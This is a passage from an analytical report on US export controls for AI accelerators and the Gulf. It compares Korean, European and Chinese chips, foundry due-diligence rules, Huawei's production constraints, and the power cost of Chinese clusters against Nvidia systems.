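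ATOM, the unrestricted chip, performs 128 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 1,024, too low for either controlled class. But it has only 16 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up half of that. ATOM reads its memory at 256 gigabytes per second, so it could generate at most 32 tokens a second for one user of that model. That is adequate for sorting documents, checking invoices or running a small Arabic chatbot in a ministry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 125 ATOMs just to hold it, and they would spend much of their time exchanging data.

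Rebellions' newer chip, REBEL-Quad, has 144 gigabytes of HBM and a TPP of about 16,000, almost the same as an H100's. Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre process. It could plausibly replace Nvidia's chips for inference, which is why BIS controls it.

Graphcore is the best-known European AI chip designer, though it has belonged to the Japanese investment group SoftBank since 2024. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala were the largest outside backers of SoftBank's first Vision Fund. Graphcore's Bow processor, launched in 2022 and made by TSMC, has a TPP of 5,600. In November 2023 Graphcore announced that it would stop selling in China because of the new US controls, even though it was a British company whose chips were made in Taiwan.

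Preferred Networks of Tokyo developed its MN-Core chips largely for its own computing and for Japanese customers. MN-Core 2 reaches about 393 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is also above the threshold. The company is also working on an inference chip with memory stacked on the processor, which would appeal more to companies that rent out language models.

The other European accelerators are mostly small or very new. Axelera AI, a Dutch company, sells a chip called Metis for cameras, robots and industrial computers. Its TPP is about 1,700, enough to be controlled if it also had a high performance density and were intended for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the strictest controls exclude some chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres. Axelera's next chip, Europa, is supposed to reach about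 5,000, which would be too high for that exemption. VSORA, a French start-up, has announced a much larger inference chip, Jotunn8, with a TPP of about 25,600.

The table applies the TPP formula to the companies' advertised peak speeds. The last column is for a data centre in Saudi Arabia.

| Chip | Designer's base | Advertised peak, trillion operations per second | TPP | US licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
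| AMD MI355X | United States | 2,500 (16-bit) | 40,000 | Yes |
| Groq, first generation | United States | 750 (8-bit) | 6,000 | Yes |
| Rebellions ATOM | South Korea | 128 (8-bit) | 1,024 | No |
| Rebellions REBEL-Quad | South Korea | 2,000 (8-bit) | 16,000 | Yes |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | South Korea | 256 (16-bit) | 4,096 | Yes, because of its density |
| Graphcore Bow | United Kingdom | 350 (16-bit) | 5,600 | Yes |
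| Preferred Networks MN-Core 2 | Japan | 393 (16-bit) | 6,300 | Yes |
| Axelera Metis | Netherlands | 214 (8-bit) | 1,700 | No, if sold for use outside data centres |
| VSORA Jotunn8 | France | 3,200 (8-bit) | 25,600 | Yes |

Even without US controls, these companies would struggle to fill a Gulf data centre. FuriosaAI's first mass-produced batch, which arrived in January 2026, was about 4,000 cards. Measured by TPP, that equals roughly 1,000 H100s, or 0.4% of what Epoch AI expects in the first phase of Stargate UAE. FuriosaAI could order more, but it would compete with Nvidia and AMD for TSMC's capacity and for the same memory.

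### What a foundry has to check

The direct product rule depends on someone knowing what a chip can do. A foundry makes chips to a customer's design, and the customer may not tell it what the finished product is for. Until 2025, BIS asked foundries to be suspicious of orders for products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and that customers might lie. A customer could order a die just below the transistor limit and pay a packaging company to combine it with others into a much more powerful product.

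The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 requires foundries and packagers to presume that any logic chip they ship is a data-centre accelerator in the strictest class if it was made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old, so the presumption also covers phone processors and car chips.

The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, most of them American, including AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. It also included Infineon of Germany, NXP of the Netherlands, Nokia of Finland, Sony and Mitsubishi of Japan, and MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, but no Korean designer. BIS trusts a listed company's description of its chips but still restricts where the company can send them, so AMD still needs a licence to ship chips to Riyadh.

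A designer without approval can be "authorized" instead if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of friendly countries, and no parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This lets companies like FuriosaAI keep ordering. The foundry must then report to BIS every quarter which chips it sold the designer and how many. It must also fill in a questionnaire about the designer, which covers details such as whether a freight company appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

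Authorised status is temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval. Applicants can be authorised for 180 days after they apply, so a company that applies on the last day could keep its status until the end of June 2027. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. A slow or unfavourable decision could disrupt a Korean start-up's manufacturing in Taiwan even if the company never sold a chip to the Gulf.

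The remaining way to overcome the presumption is for the company that packages the chip to confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That company must be either an approved packager or the foundry itself, packaging outside China and the other embargoed countries. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The H100, by comparison, has 80 billion. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), there are 24 approved packagers, six of them Korean, and smaller designers without approval were the main users of this route.

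In November 2026, BIS barred designers from using the transistor-counting route if they or their ultimate parent are based in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to 이, the aim was to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces from Korean and Taiwanese foundries. But D:4 also includes every Gulf monarchy except the UAE.

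### Designing a chip in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia wants its own chip design industry, and its National Semiconductor Hub aims to attract 50 design companies by 2030. Designing an accelerator in Riyadh wouldn't free Humain from US controls. TSMC or Samsung would have to make the chip with the same American tools, and delivering it to a Saudi data centre would require the same licence as delivering an H100.

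The November change mostly affects less powerful Saudi chips. For example, a Riyadh start-up might design a 7-nanometre processor for monitoring oil wells, with 10 billion transistors and no HBM. Before November, an approved packager could have certified the transistor count and shipped the chip home without a licence. Now the start-up needs either approval as a designer or a licence, even though the chip isn't an AI accelerator. It can't be an authorised designer, because Saudi Arabia isn't in either of the friendly country groups. It can apply to be an approved one, but the US committee that decides considers the home country's export controls and its support for the multilateral control regimes, as well as the company's own record.

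Even test samples could need a licence. BIS has a licence exception for developing and producing advanced chips, but for this class of chip it covers only designs from approved or authorised companies. It is also limited to private-sector users, and Humain, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund, probably doesn't qualify.

The July Federal Register notice left Emirati designers better off, perhaps by accident, by moving the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, one of the friendly groups. On a plain reading, an Abu Dhabi designer can now become authorised if it applies in time, and the November restriction no longer applies to it. G42 could in principle design an accelerator, have TSMC make it and install it in Abu Dhabi without a licence, as long as it stayed on the UAE's list of approved recipients.

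That fits badly with one of BIS's original reasons for trusting designers in these countries, which was that the countries belonged to multilateral export control regimes. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the UAE is the only A:5 country that doesn't belong to these regimes. BIS could remove the advantage with a short amendment, and probably would if a Chinese company started designing chips through Abu Dhabi.

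The US government can also intervene while a chip is still being designed. Chip design software runs on licence keys that the vendor renews, and BIS clarified in 2024 that it controls these keys in the same way as the software they unlock. A Gulf designer that fell out with Washington could lose its design tools partway through a multi-year project.

Buying a foreign chip designer wouldn't free a Gulf buyer from US controls either. If Aramco bought all of Rebellions, Rebellions would lose the transistor-counting route for its smaller chips because its ultimate parent would be in a D:4 country. Its larger chips would still need the same licence to be shipped to Riyadh.

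### Could an ally break ranks?

South Korea or Japan could tell its companies to ignore the direct product rule. Neither has ever agreed that Washington should decide what Korean or Japanese companies sell to Saudi ones, and US allies have defied this kind of control before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to block a Soviet gas pipeline by extending its export controls to European companies that made equipment under American licences. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway. Washington punished several of them, then dropped the controls in November.

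But the Europeans could build the pipeline without further American help, because a French company, Alsthom, already knew how to make the turbine rotors that the United States was withholding. A chip factory, by contrast, needs a steady supply of spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, much of it from American companies. TSMC or Samsung would be risking its whole advanced chip business to deliver a few thousand accelerators to Riyadh. A government order would do little to make that risk worth taking, and TSMC answers to Taiwan's government, not South Korea's.

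South Korea has other reasons to avoid a confrontation. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and Korean companies. Samsung and SK Hynix need US permission to equip their factories in China, and Nvidia is SK Hynix's most important HBM customer. BIS's November threat to penalise countries that tolerate evasion was about Chinese access to computing power, but Korean ministers could easily imagine similar penalties for an unlicensed sale to Saudi Arabia.

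Seoul is more likely to lobby quietly. It could ask BIS to approve Rebellions as a designer and to license its sales to Aramco, presenting the company as a trusted alternative to Huawei. Washington might well agree, which would give Saudi Arabia another supplier. But Rebellions would still need US permission to sell its chips, so it would be no use to a buyer that Washington had decided to refuse.

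The United States has less leverage over China's chipmakers, even though BIS claims jurisdiction over many of their chips too. Huawei and SMIC, its main foundry, are already on the Entity List and have spent years learning to work without American approval. The United States can still obstruct them and threaten their customers, but it has no cooperation left to withdraw. A Gulf buyer can get small chips for modest inference from Korea or Europe without a licence, but if it wants tens of thousands of data-centre accelerators against Washington's wishes, it would have to seek them from a Chinese company.

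## How many AI chips China can make and spare for export

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. On paper, these chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's output that year. Chinese companies already want more of Huawei's Ascend chips than it can deliver, so a Gulf buyer could get a large number only if Huawei delayed orders from Chinese customers.

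### Wafers and yield

SMIC makes most Ascend processors. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC instead uses deep ultraviolet light, which has a much longer wavelength, so it has to print each fine pattern in several overlapping passes. Each pass takes machine time and can be slightly misaligned. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

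The extra passes also tend to lower the yield, the share of dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that work. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's view that this would make it hard for Huawei to match American chips on cost.

Yield falls steeply as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so it would supply enough good dies for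 about seven 910Cs or twenty-five 950s. That difference probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies. Real yields may be better than these estimates, since a manufacturer can often switch off a faulty section of a die and use the rest.

Huawei gave up some performance in return. A 950 is about half as fast at arithmetic as an H100, and a 910C is about three quarters as fast. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that, under Huawei's published plans, its 2026 chip would be weaker than its predecessor, and took this as a possible sign of manufacturing trouble.

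Even so, SMIC probably has enough wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated its capacity for 7-nanometre and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 25 chips per wafer, the roughly one million 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need only about 3,500 wafers a month.

Huawei describes supply as tighter than that. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said in September 2026 that China's advanced chip factories couldn't keep up with fast-growing demand, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. SMIC has to divide its capacity among Huawei's phones, its accelerators and the chips of its Chinese rivals, so Huawei could be short of wafers even if the total supply looks ample.

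### The dies from TSMC

For a while, Huawei avoided SMIC's limits by using dies from Taiwan. Epoch AI says Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a shell company. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

Huawei's stock of Taiwanese-made dies has probably run out or nearly so. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that it would run out within nine months, by about June 2026. Epoch AI's model also has it running out during 2026. Both are estimates, not counts of Huawei's inventory, so some dies may remain. But Huawei designed the 950 around dies that SMIC can make in quantity, which suggests that Huawei was planning for the Taiwanese supply to end.

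### Memory and packaging

HBM is harder to replace. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the months before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Most came from Samsung, which shipped 11.4 million stacks to China, according to Wccftech.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million. Each 910C contains eight stacks, but about one package in five fails when a packaging firm joins the processor dies and memory, so Huawei needs ten stacks for every 910C it can sell. On these assumptions, it had used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025, which left enough for 280,000 more chips. Smuggled memory had replaced some of the stacks Huawei would otherwise have used, saving enough for another 150,000. Epoch AI therefore estimates 430,000 910Cs for 2026.

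Packaging is one of China's strengths, because its firms have packaged chips for foreign companies for decades. But a failed package can waste two good dies and eight stacks of memory that Huawei can't easily replace. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, while SMIC's process will improve only slightly in that time. Most of the gain therefore has to come from bigger dies or more dies in each package, and both create more chances for failure.

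With the imported stock of HBM gone, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes about five months, so little of the 2026 increase reaches customers that year. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 units of the 950DT, the version of the 950 for training models and generating text. Smuggled HBM might add 80,000 units. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for grey-market HBM.

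The remaining 750,000 chips are 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's request and memory speed matters less. China could most easily make more of this chip, but it is the least useful for generating long answers.

### Cambricon and the smaller makers

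Cambricon, a Beijing company and Huawei's main domestic rival, aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but like Huawei it needs SMIC's wafers, according to Tom's Hardware. Its newest chip, the 690, performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second and carries 196 gigabytes of HBM, according to a brokerage report described in Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). Half a million 690s would need 98 million gigabytes of HBM, about four times as much as Epoch AI expects all of Huawei's 950DTs with Chinese memory to contain. Cambricon could get closer to its target by making older chips with less memory, but 500,000 of those would provide much less computing power.

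Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design accelerators. They compete with Huawei for largely the same memory and foundry capacity, so if one of them makes more chips, Huawei may make fewer. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestically produced AI computing at about 80%. If so, all Chinese makers will produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026.

### How far the estimates differ

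Official US estimates used to be much lower. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Tech Edition (2025) contrasts that figure with a Mizuho Securities estimate of up to 700,000. Epoch AI later put the number for 2025 at 800,000.

Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, about double the 2025 number, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Its plan for the whole Ascend line was up to 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

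Where a source doesn't give H100 equivalents, the table converts its chip counts using the ratios above, about 0.76 for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950. The SemiAnalysis row applies the yield example to 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, the most that SemiAnalysis thought Ascend production would need. The 2027 row interpolates between Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and 2028.

| Source | Year | What it counts | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
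|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | 2025 | Ascend | Up to 200,000 | Up to 150,000 |
| Mizuho, in Tech Edition | 2025 | Ascend 910 series | Up to 700,000 | Up to 530,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Ascend | 800,000 | Roughly 500,000 |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 2026 | 910C only | 600,000 | 460,000 |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | 2026 | Ascend, 1.6 million dies | 800,000 with two dies each | Up to 610,000 |
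| Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascend | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascend with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | 2026 | Cambricon's target | 500,000 | Up to 350,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | Ascend 950 dies, if memory were unlimited | About 6 million | 3 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations | To 2027 | All Chinese makers | – | Under 3 million |
| Interpolation | 2027 | Ascend with Chinese HBM | – | 350,000 to 550,000 |
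| Epoch AI | 2028 | Ascend with Chinese HBM | – | About 1 million |

Estimates differ partly because they count different things. A 910C has two dies, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 910Cs. A 950PR and a 910C each count as one chip, but the 950PR does only two thirds as much arithmetic. The biggest difference is whether an estimate includes foreign parts. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 falls from the equivalent of 880,000 H100s to 120,000 if it excludes chips made with imported memory and chips that don't use HBM.

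The official 2025 estimate may have been low for the same reason, if it counted only what SMIC could make and left out the Taiwanese dies. Later evidence supports the higher numbers. In September 2026, Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 of its large 910C systems. If each had the full 384 chips, they would hold about 384,000 in total, although Huawei made some of those in 2026.

Epoch AI's 2026 figure could still be too high. According to Huxiu, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the autumn that the 950PR was on sale only in modest quantities. He expected systems built from the 950DT to ship in volume at the end of the year or early in 2027. If Huawei sold half as many 950PRs as planned and all the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, its 2026 output would be equivalent to a little over 500,000 H100s.

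Supply may not be much better in 2027 either. If Huawei made another 750,000 950PRs on top of what Chinese HBM allows, the total would be equivalent to about 730,000 to 930,000 H100s. Smuggling or a faster expansion at CXMT could raise that total.

### Demand inside China

Xu also said that Ascend supply was far short of domestic demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion overseas. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported the same decision in September. Shortages and rising prices support Xu's account. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) found in August that there were no more 910Cs to buy. Reuters reports that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 between January and September. Huawei's quotes for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50% in two months, before it had shipped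 in volume.

Expensive memory explains part of these increases, but customers are also competing for chips. Iluvatar doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, to 100,000 chips and gave ByteDance GPUs it had set aside for itself. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

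Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how little computing China has to spare. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. They concluded that the three operating buildings held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

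Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it had only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in late November, now puts the site at 1,475,000 H100s, which would lower that figure to between 5 and 6%. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should hold about three times as much computing power as Horinger.

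The Chinese government adds to demand for Huawei's Ascends and rival Chinese chips by pressing companies to buy domestic chips instead of Nvidia's. Analysts expect Chinese makers to supply 90% of China's AI accelerator market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

Beijing could also stop exports directly, because China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require licences for sensitive goods and technology. It has little need to do so while Huawei is holding back from foreign markets. If the government wanted chips exported, it would have to get involved in deciding which Chinese customers should wait while chips went to Saudi Arabia.

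### Would selling H200s to China free Ascend chips?

Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. In theory, selling it to China could free Huawei chips for export. One H200 has the computing power of two Ascend 950s, so a Chinese company that bought 10,000 H200s could cancel an order for 20,000 Ascend 950s, which Huawei could then offer to Humain. In that case, relaxing US controls on China would have weakened US influence over Gulf buyers.

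This works only if Chinese companies want a fixed amount of computing power. They now want more than they can get, so a company that bought H200s would probably keep its Ascend order too. If it did cancel, another Chinese customer would be waiting to buy the chips.

Nvidia has also sold few H200s under the new licences. They made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, which is fewer than 30,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. If Epoch AI's estimate for the year is right, Huawei produces about seven times as much computing power in an average quarter as those H200s provide. Nvidia didn't manage to sell all the H200s that BIS had approved.

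One reason is that Chinese companies can't meet both governments' conditions. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad, while US regulators require Chinese customers to use these H200s only inside China.

Much larger H200 sales to China could take enough of Huawei's business at home that it would look for customers in the Gulf. Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. But the January rule limits China to half of what American customers receive, so American customers would have to take six million H200s for China to get three million. Six million is about as many AI chips as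 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell worldwide in 2026. Beijing would probably also protect Huawei's home market long before sales reached that level.

### What China could spare

China has no commercial surplus of AI chips, because Huawei can sell every Ascend it makes to Chinese customers. The government could still decide to export some to gain a foothold in the Gulf, even if Chinese customers had to wait longer. The number would depend on a political judgement, but 5% of Huawei's output seems a generous upper limit during a shortage. That would be equivalent to about 44,000 H100s on Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 output, or 25,000 on the lower figure of about 500,000 for the year.

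Cottier and Bye count one Nvidia B300, the processor in a GB300, as about 2.5 H100s. The November 2025 approvals for Humain and G42 allowed each company 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. To match one company's approval, Huawei would have to export about 115,000 910Cs, which is more than it has running at Horinger, or about 173,000 950DTs, which is more than half of the expected production for 2026.

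China could therefore plausibly spare the equivalent of between zero and about 45,000 H100s for export in 2026, or at most half of one approved Gulf order. The range for 2027 is similar, unless Huawei finds a large new source of memory. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, and 5% of that would fill seven to ten orders the size of Humain's.

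## What a cluster of Chinese chips costs in performance and electricity

If Huawei exported accelerators to the Gulf, buyers would need many more of them than of Nvidia's, and more electricity to run them. For the same 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's newest system takes about four times as much power as Nvidia's GB300. It takes about five times as much as Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation, at 16 bits and about twelve times as much at 8 bits. The data centre space and grid connections needed to use the extra electricity are a bigger problem than its cost.

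### The chips compared

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, without the speedup from sparsity. Developers mostly train models with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and often use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers for inference because shorter numbers use less memory. "Link" is the bandwidth of the chip's connection to other accelerators in the same system, counting both directions. Power is the whole system's consumption per accelerator, except where the table gives the figure for the chip alone.

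| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory, GB | Memory speed, TB/s | Link, TB/s | Power, kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 390 | – | – | 64 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 (chip) |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Ascend 950PR (2025 plan) | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | 486 | 919 | 1,783 | 96 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 (chip) |
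| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

These are mostly manufacturers' figures, and no independent laboratory has confirmed the Chinese ones. The 950DT figures are Huawei's published totals for a 64-chip cabinet, divided by 64. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia, which fits 40,000 of the chips into a 100-megawatt data centre. The GB300's power figure is from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* and includes a share of the cooling. The 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so the 910B's speeds are roughly half the 910C's. The 950PR's planned memory is from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The chip on sale may be a little slower, since Spheron puts its memory speed at 1.4 terabytes per second.

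The 950DT fell short of its plan too. When Eric Xu announced it, in a speech published as Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, it was to have 144 gigabytes of memory. Huawei now lists 96, and the arithmetic is about a tenth slower than planned. (Nvidia also missed a target: Hashrate Index lists Rubin's memory speed as 22 terabytes per second, and Nvidia now gives 19.2.)

The 950DT is slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic, but it has faster memory and a faster link, and unlike the 910C it can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. It comes closest to Nvidia's H200, with half the arithmetic speed and five sixths of the memory speed. So a Gulf buyer that switched to Huawei in 2027 would get a chip a bit worse than the one Nvidia was selling in 2024.

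### Joining more chips together

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, which went on sale in 2025, links 384 910Cs so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, its rival at the time, links 72 chips. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), each 910C is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's chips, but Huawei uses five times as many. The whole system therefore does 300 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) at 16 bits, against 180 for the NVL72, and has 3.6 times as much memory.

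Huawei's chips are harder to connect than Nvidia's because they are farther apart. Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one cabinet and connects them with copper cables, which are cheap and reliable and use little power. Huawei's CloudMatrix fills 16 cabinets, 12 for the accelerators and 4 for the switches between them. Xu says copper can connect two cabinets at most, so Huawei has to use optical fibre. A transceiver at each end of a fibre converts electrical signals into light or back again. CloudMatrix needs 6,912 transceivers, or 18 for every accelerator, and each one draws power and can fail.

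If a transceiver lasts a hundred years on average, a system with 6,912 of them has one break about every five days. In a data centre with 400 such systems, one breaks about every 19 minutes. A single broken link can stall a training run that is waiting for data from the chips behind it, unless the system quickly reroutes the data. Nvidia had a similar design in 2022, a 256-chip system called Ranger. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia dropped it because the optics made the machine too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

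Xu says Huawei's newer systems detect a faulty optical path and switch to another within about 100 billionths of a second, and that the company has made its optical connections 100 times more reliable. For the next generation, Huawei is moving the optical parts next to the chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that 5,500 of the new units replace 40,000 ordinary transceivers in a system of 4,096 chips and save more than 550 kilowatts. That saving is about 130 watts per chip, a rough indication of how much power ordinary transceivers use. Huawei puts the system's availability at 99.8%, or about 17 hours of downtime a year.

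Huawei's systems have also turned out smaller than promised. Xu announced an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips, but Huawei's product page describes one with up to 1,024 chips in 16 computing cabinets. Together, those cabinets do about 940 petaflops at 8 bits, less than the 1,260 petaflops of a single cabinet of 72 Rubin chips.

Even so, large linked systems have advantages. A GB300 can send 900 gigabytes per second to any of the other 71 chips in its cabinet, but only about 100 to a chip in another cabinet. Huawei's fast connection links each chip to up to 1,023 others. The 950DT's link is nearly as fast as the GB300's, but its processor is only a fifth as fast, so it should spend less of its time waiting for data. Huawei can make up for less powerful chips by linking more of them, but every additional chip uses electricity.

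### The electricity bill for a 2025 system

Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix system draws 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 2025 GB200 NVL72 draws 145, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

559 kW ÷ 300 petaflops = 1.86 kW per petaflop

145 kW ÷ 180 petaflops = 0.81 kW per petaflop

So Huawei's system needs 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic. (The original article by Patel and colleagues gives 2.5, because it uses a slightly larger difference in total power.)

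A computing load that takes 100 megawatts on the Nvidia system would take 231 on Huawei's. If electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 131 megawatts cost:

131 MW × 8,760 hours × $50 per MWh = $57 million a year

That is less than 8% of the annual cost of 100 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, which is $760 million at Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE.

But the buyer would also need data center space for the extra 131 megawatts. Humain's construction contract for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh is worth about $1 billion, so that space might cost $1.3 billion, as much as the extra electricity would cost over 23 years.

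The buyer would also need about 159,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to replace 50,000 of Nvidia's. That is 1.5 times as many as Huawei has at Horinger.

### The same sum for 2026

The gap is wider for the systems on sale now. An Atlas 950 cabinet with 64 950DTs draws about 100 kilowatts and delivers 31.1 petaflops at 16-bit precision, or 3.2 kilowatts per petaflop. That is much worse than CloudMatrix, mainly because the 950DT is slower at 16-bit arithmetic than the 910C. The GB300 draws 0.85 kilowatts per petaflop and Rubin about 0.63.

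The table shows how much power Atlas 950 cabinets would need to match 100 megawatts of each Nvidia system. The amount depends on what limits the work, so the table has a row for each kind of arithmetic and one for memory speed.

| What limits the work | Power to match 100 MW of GB300s | 950DTs needed | Power to match 100 MW of Rubins | 950DTs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 380 MW | 243,000 | 510 MW | 329,000 |
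| 8-bit arithmetic | 400 MW | 257,000 | 1,190 MW | 762,000 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 620 MW | 397,000 | 1,230 MW | 785,000 |
| Memory speed | 150 MW | 94,000 | 300 MW | 192,000 |

At five cents per kilowatt-hour, matching the GB300s at 16 bits costs an extra $122 million a year in electricity, and matching the Rubins at 8 bits costs an extra $480 million. Matching the Rubins would also take more than twice as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

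These figures probably understate Huawei's disadvantage. Its 100 kilowatts cover one cabinet and leave out the data centre's cooling plant and any separate cabinets of switches, while the Nvidia figures include at least some cooling. On the other hand, Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubins per 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each, depends on the operator using its power-management software. Humain plans on 3.3 kilowatts per Rubin. At that level, Huawei's system would need about nine times as much power as Rubin for the same amount of 8-bit computing, and four times as much for 16-bit.

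### Why training suffers more than inference

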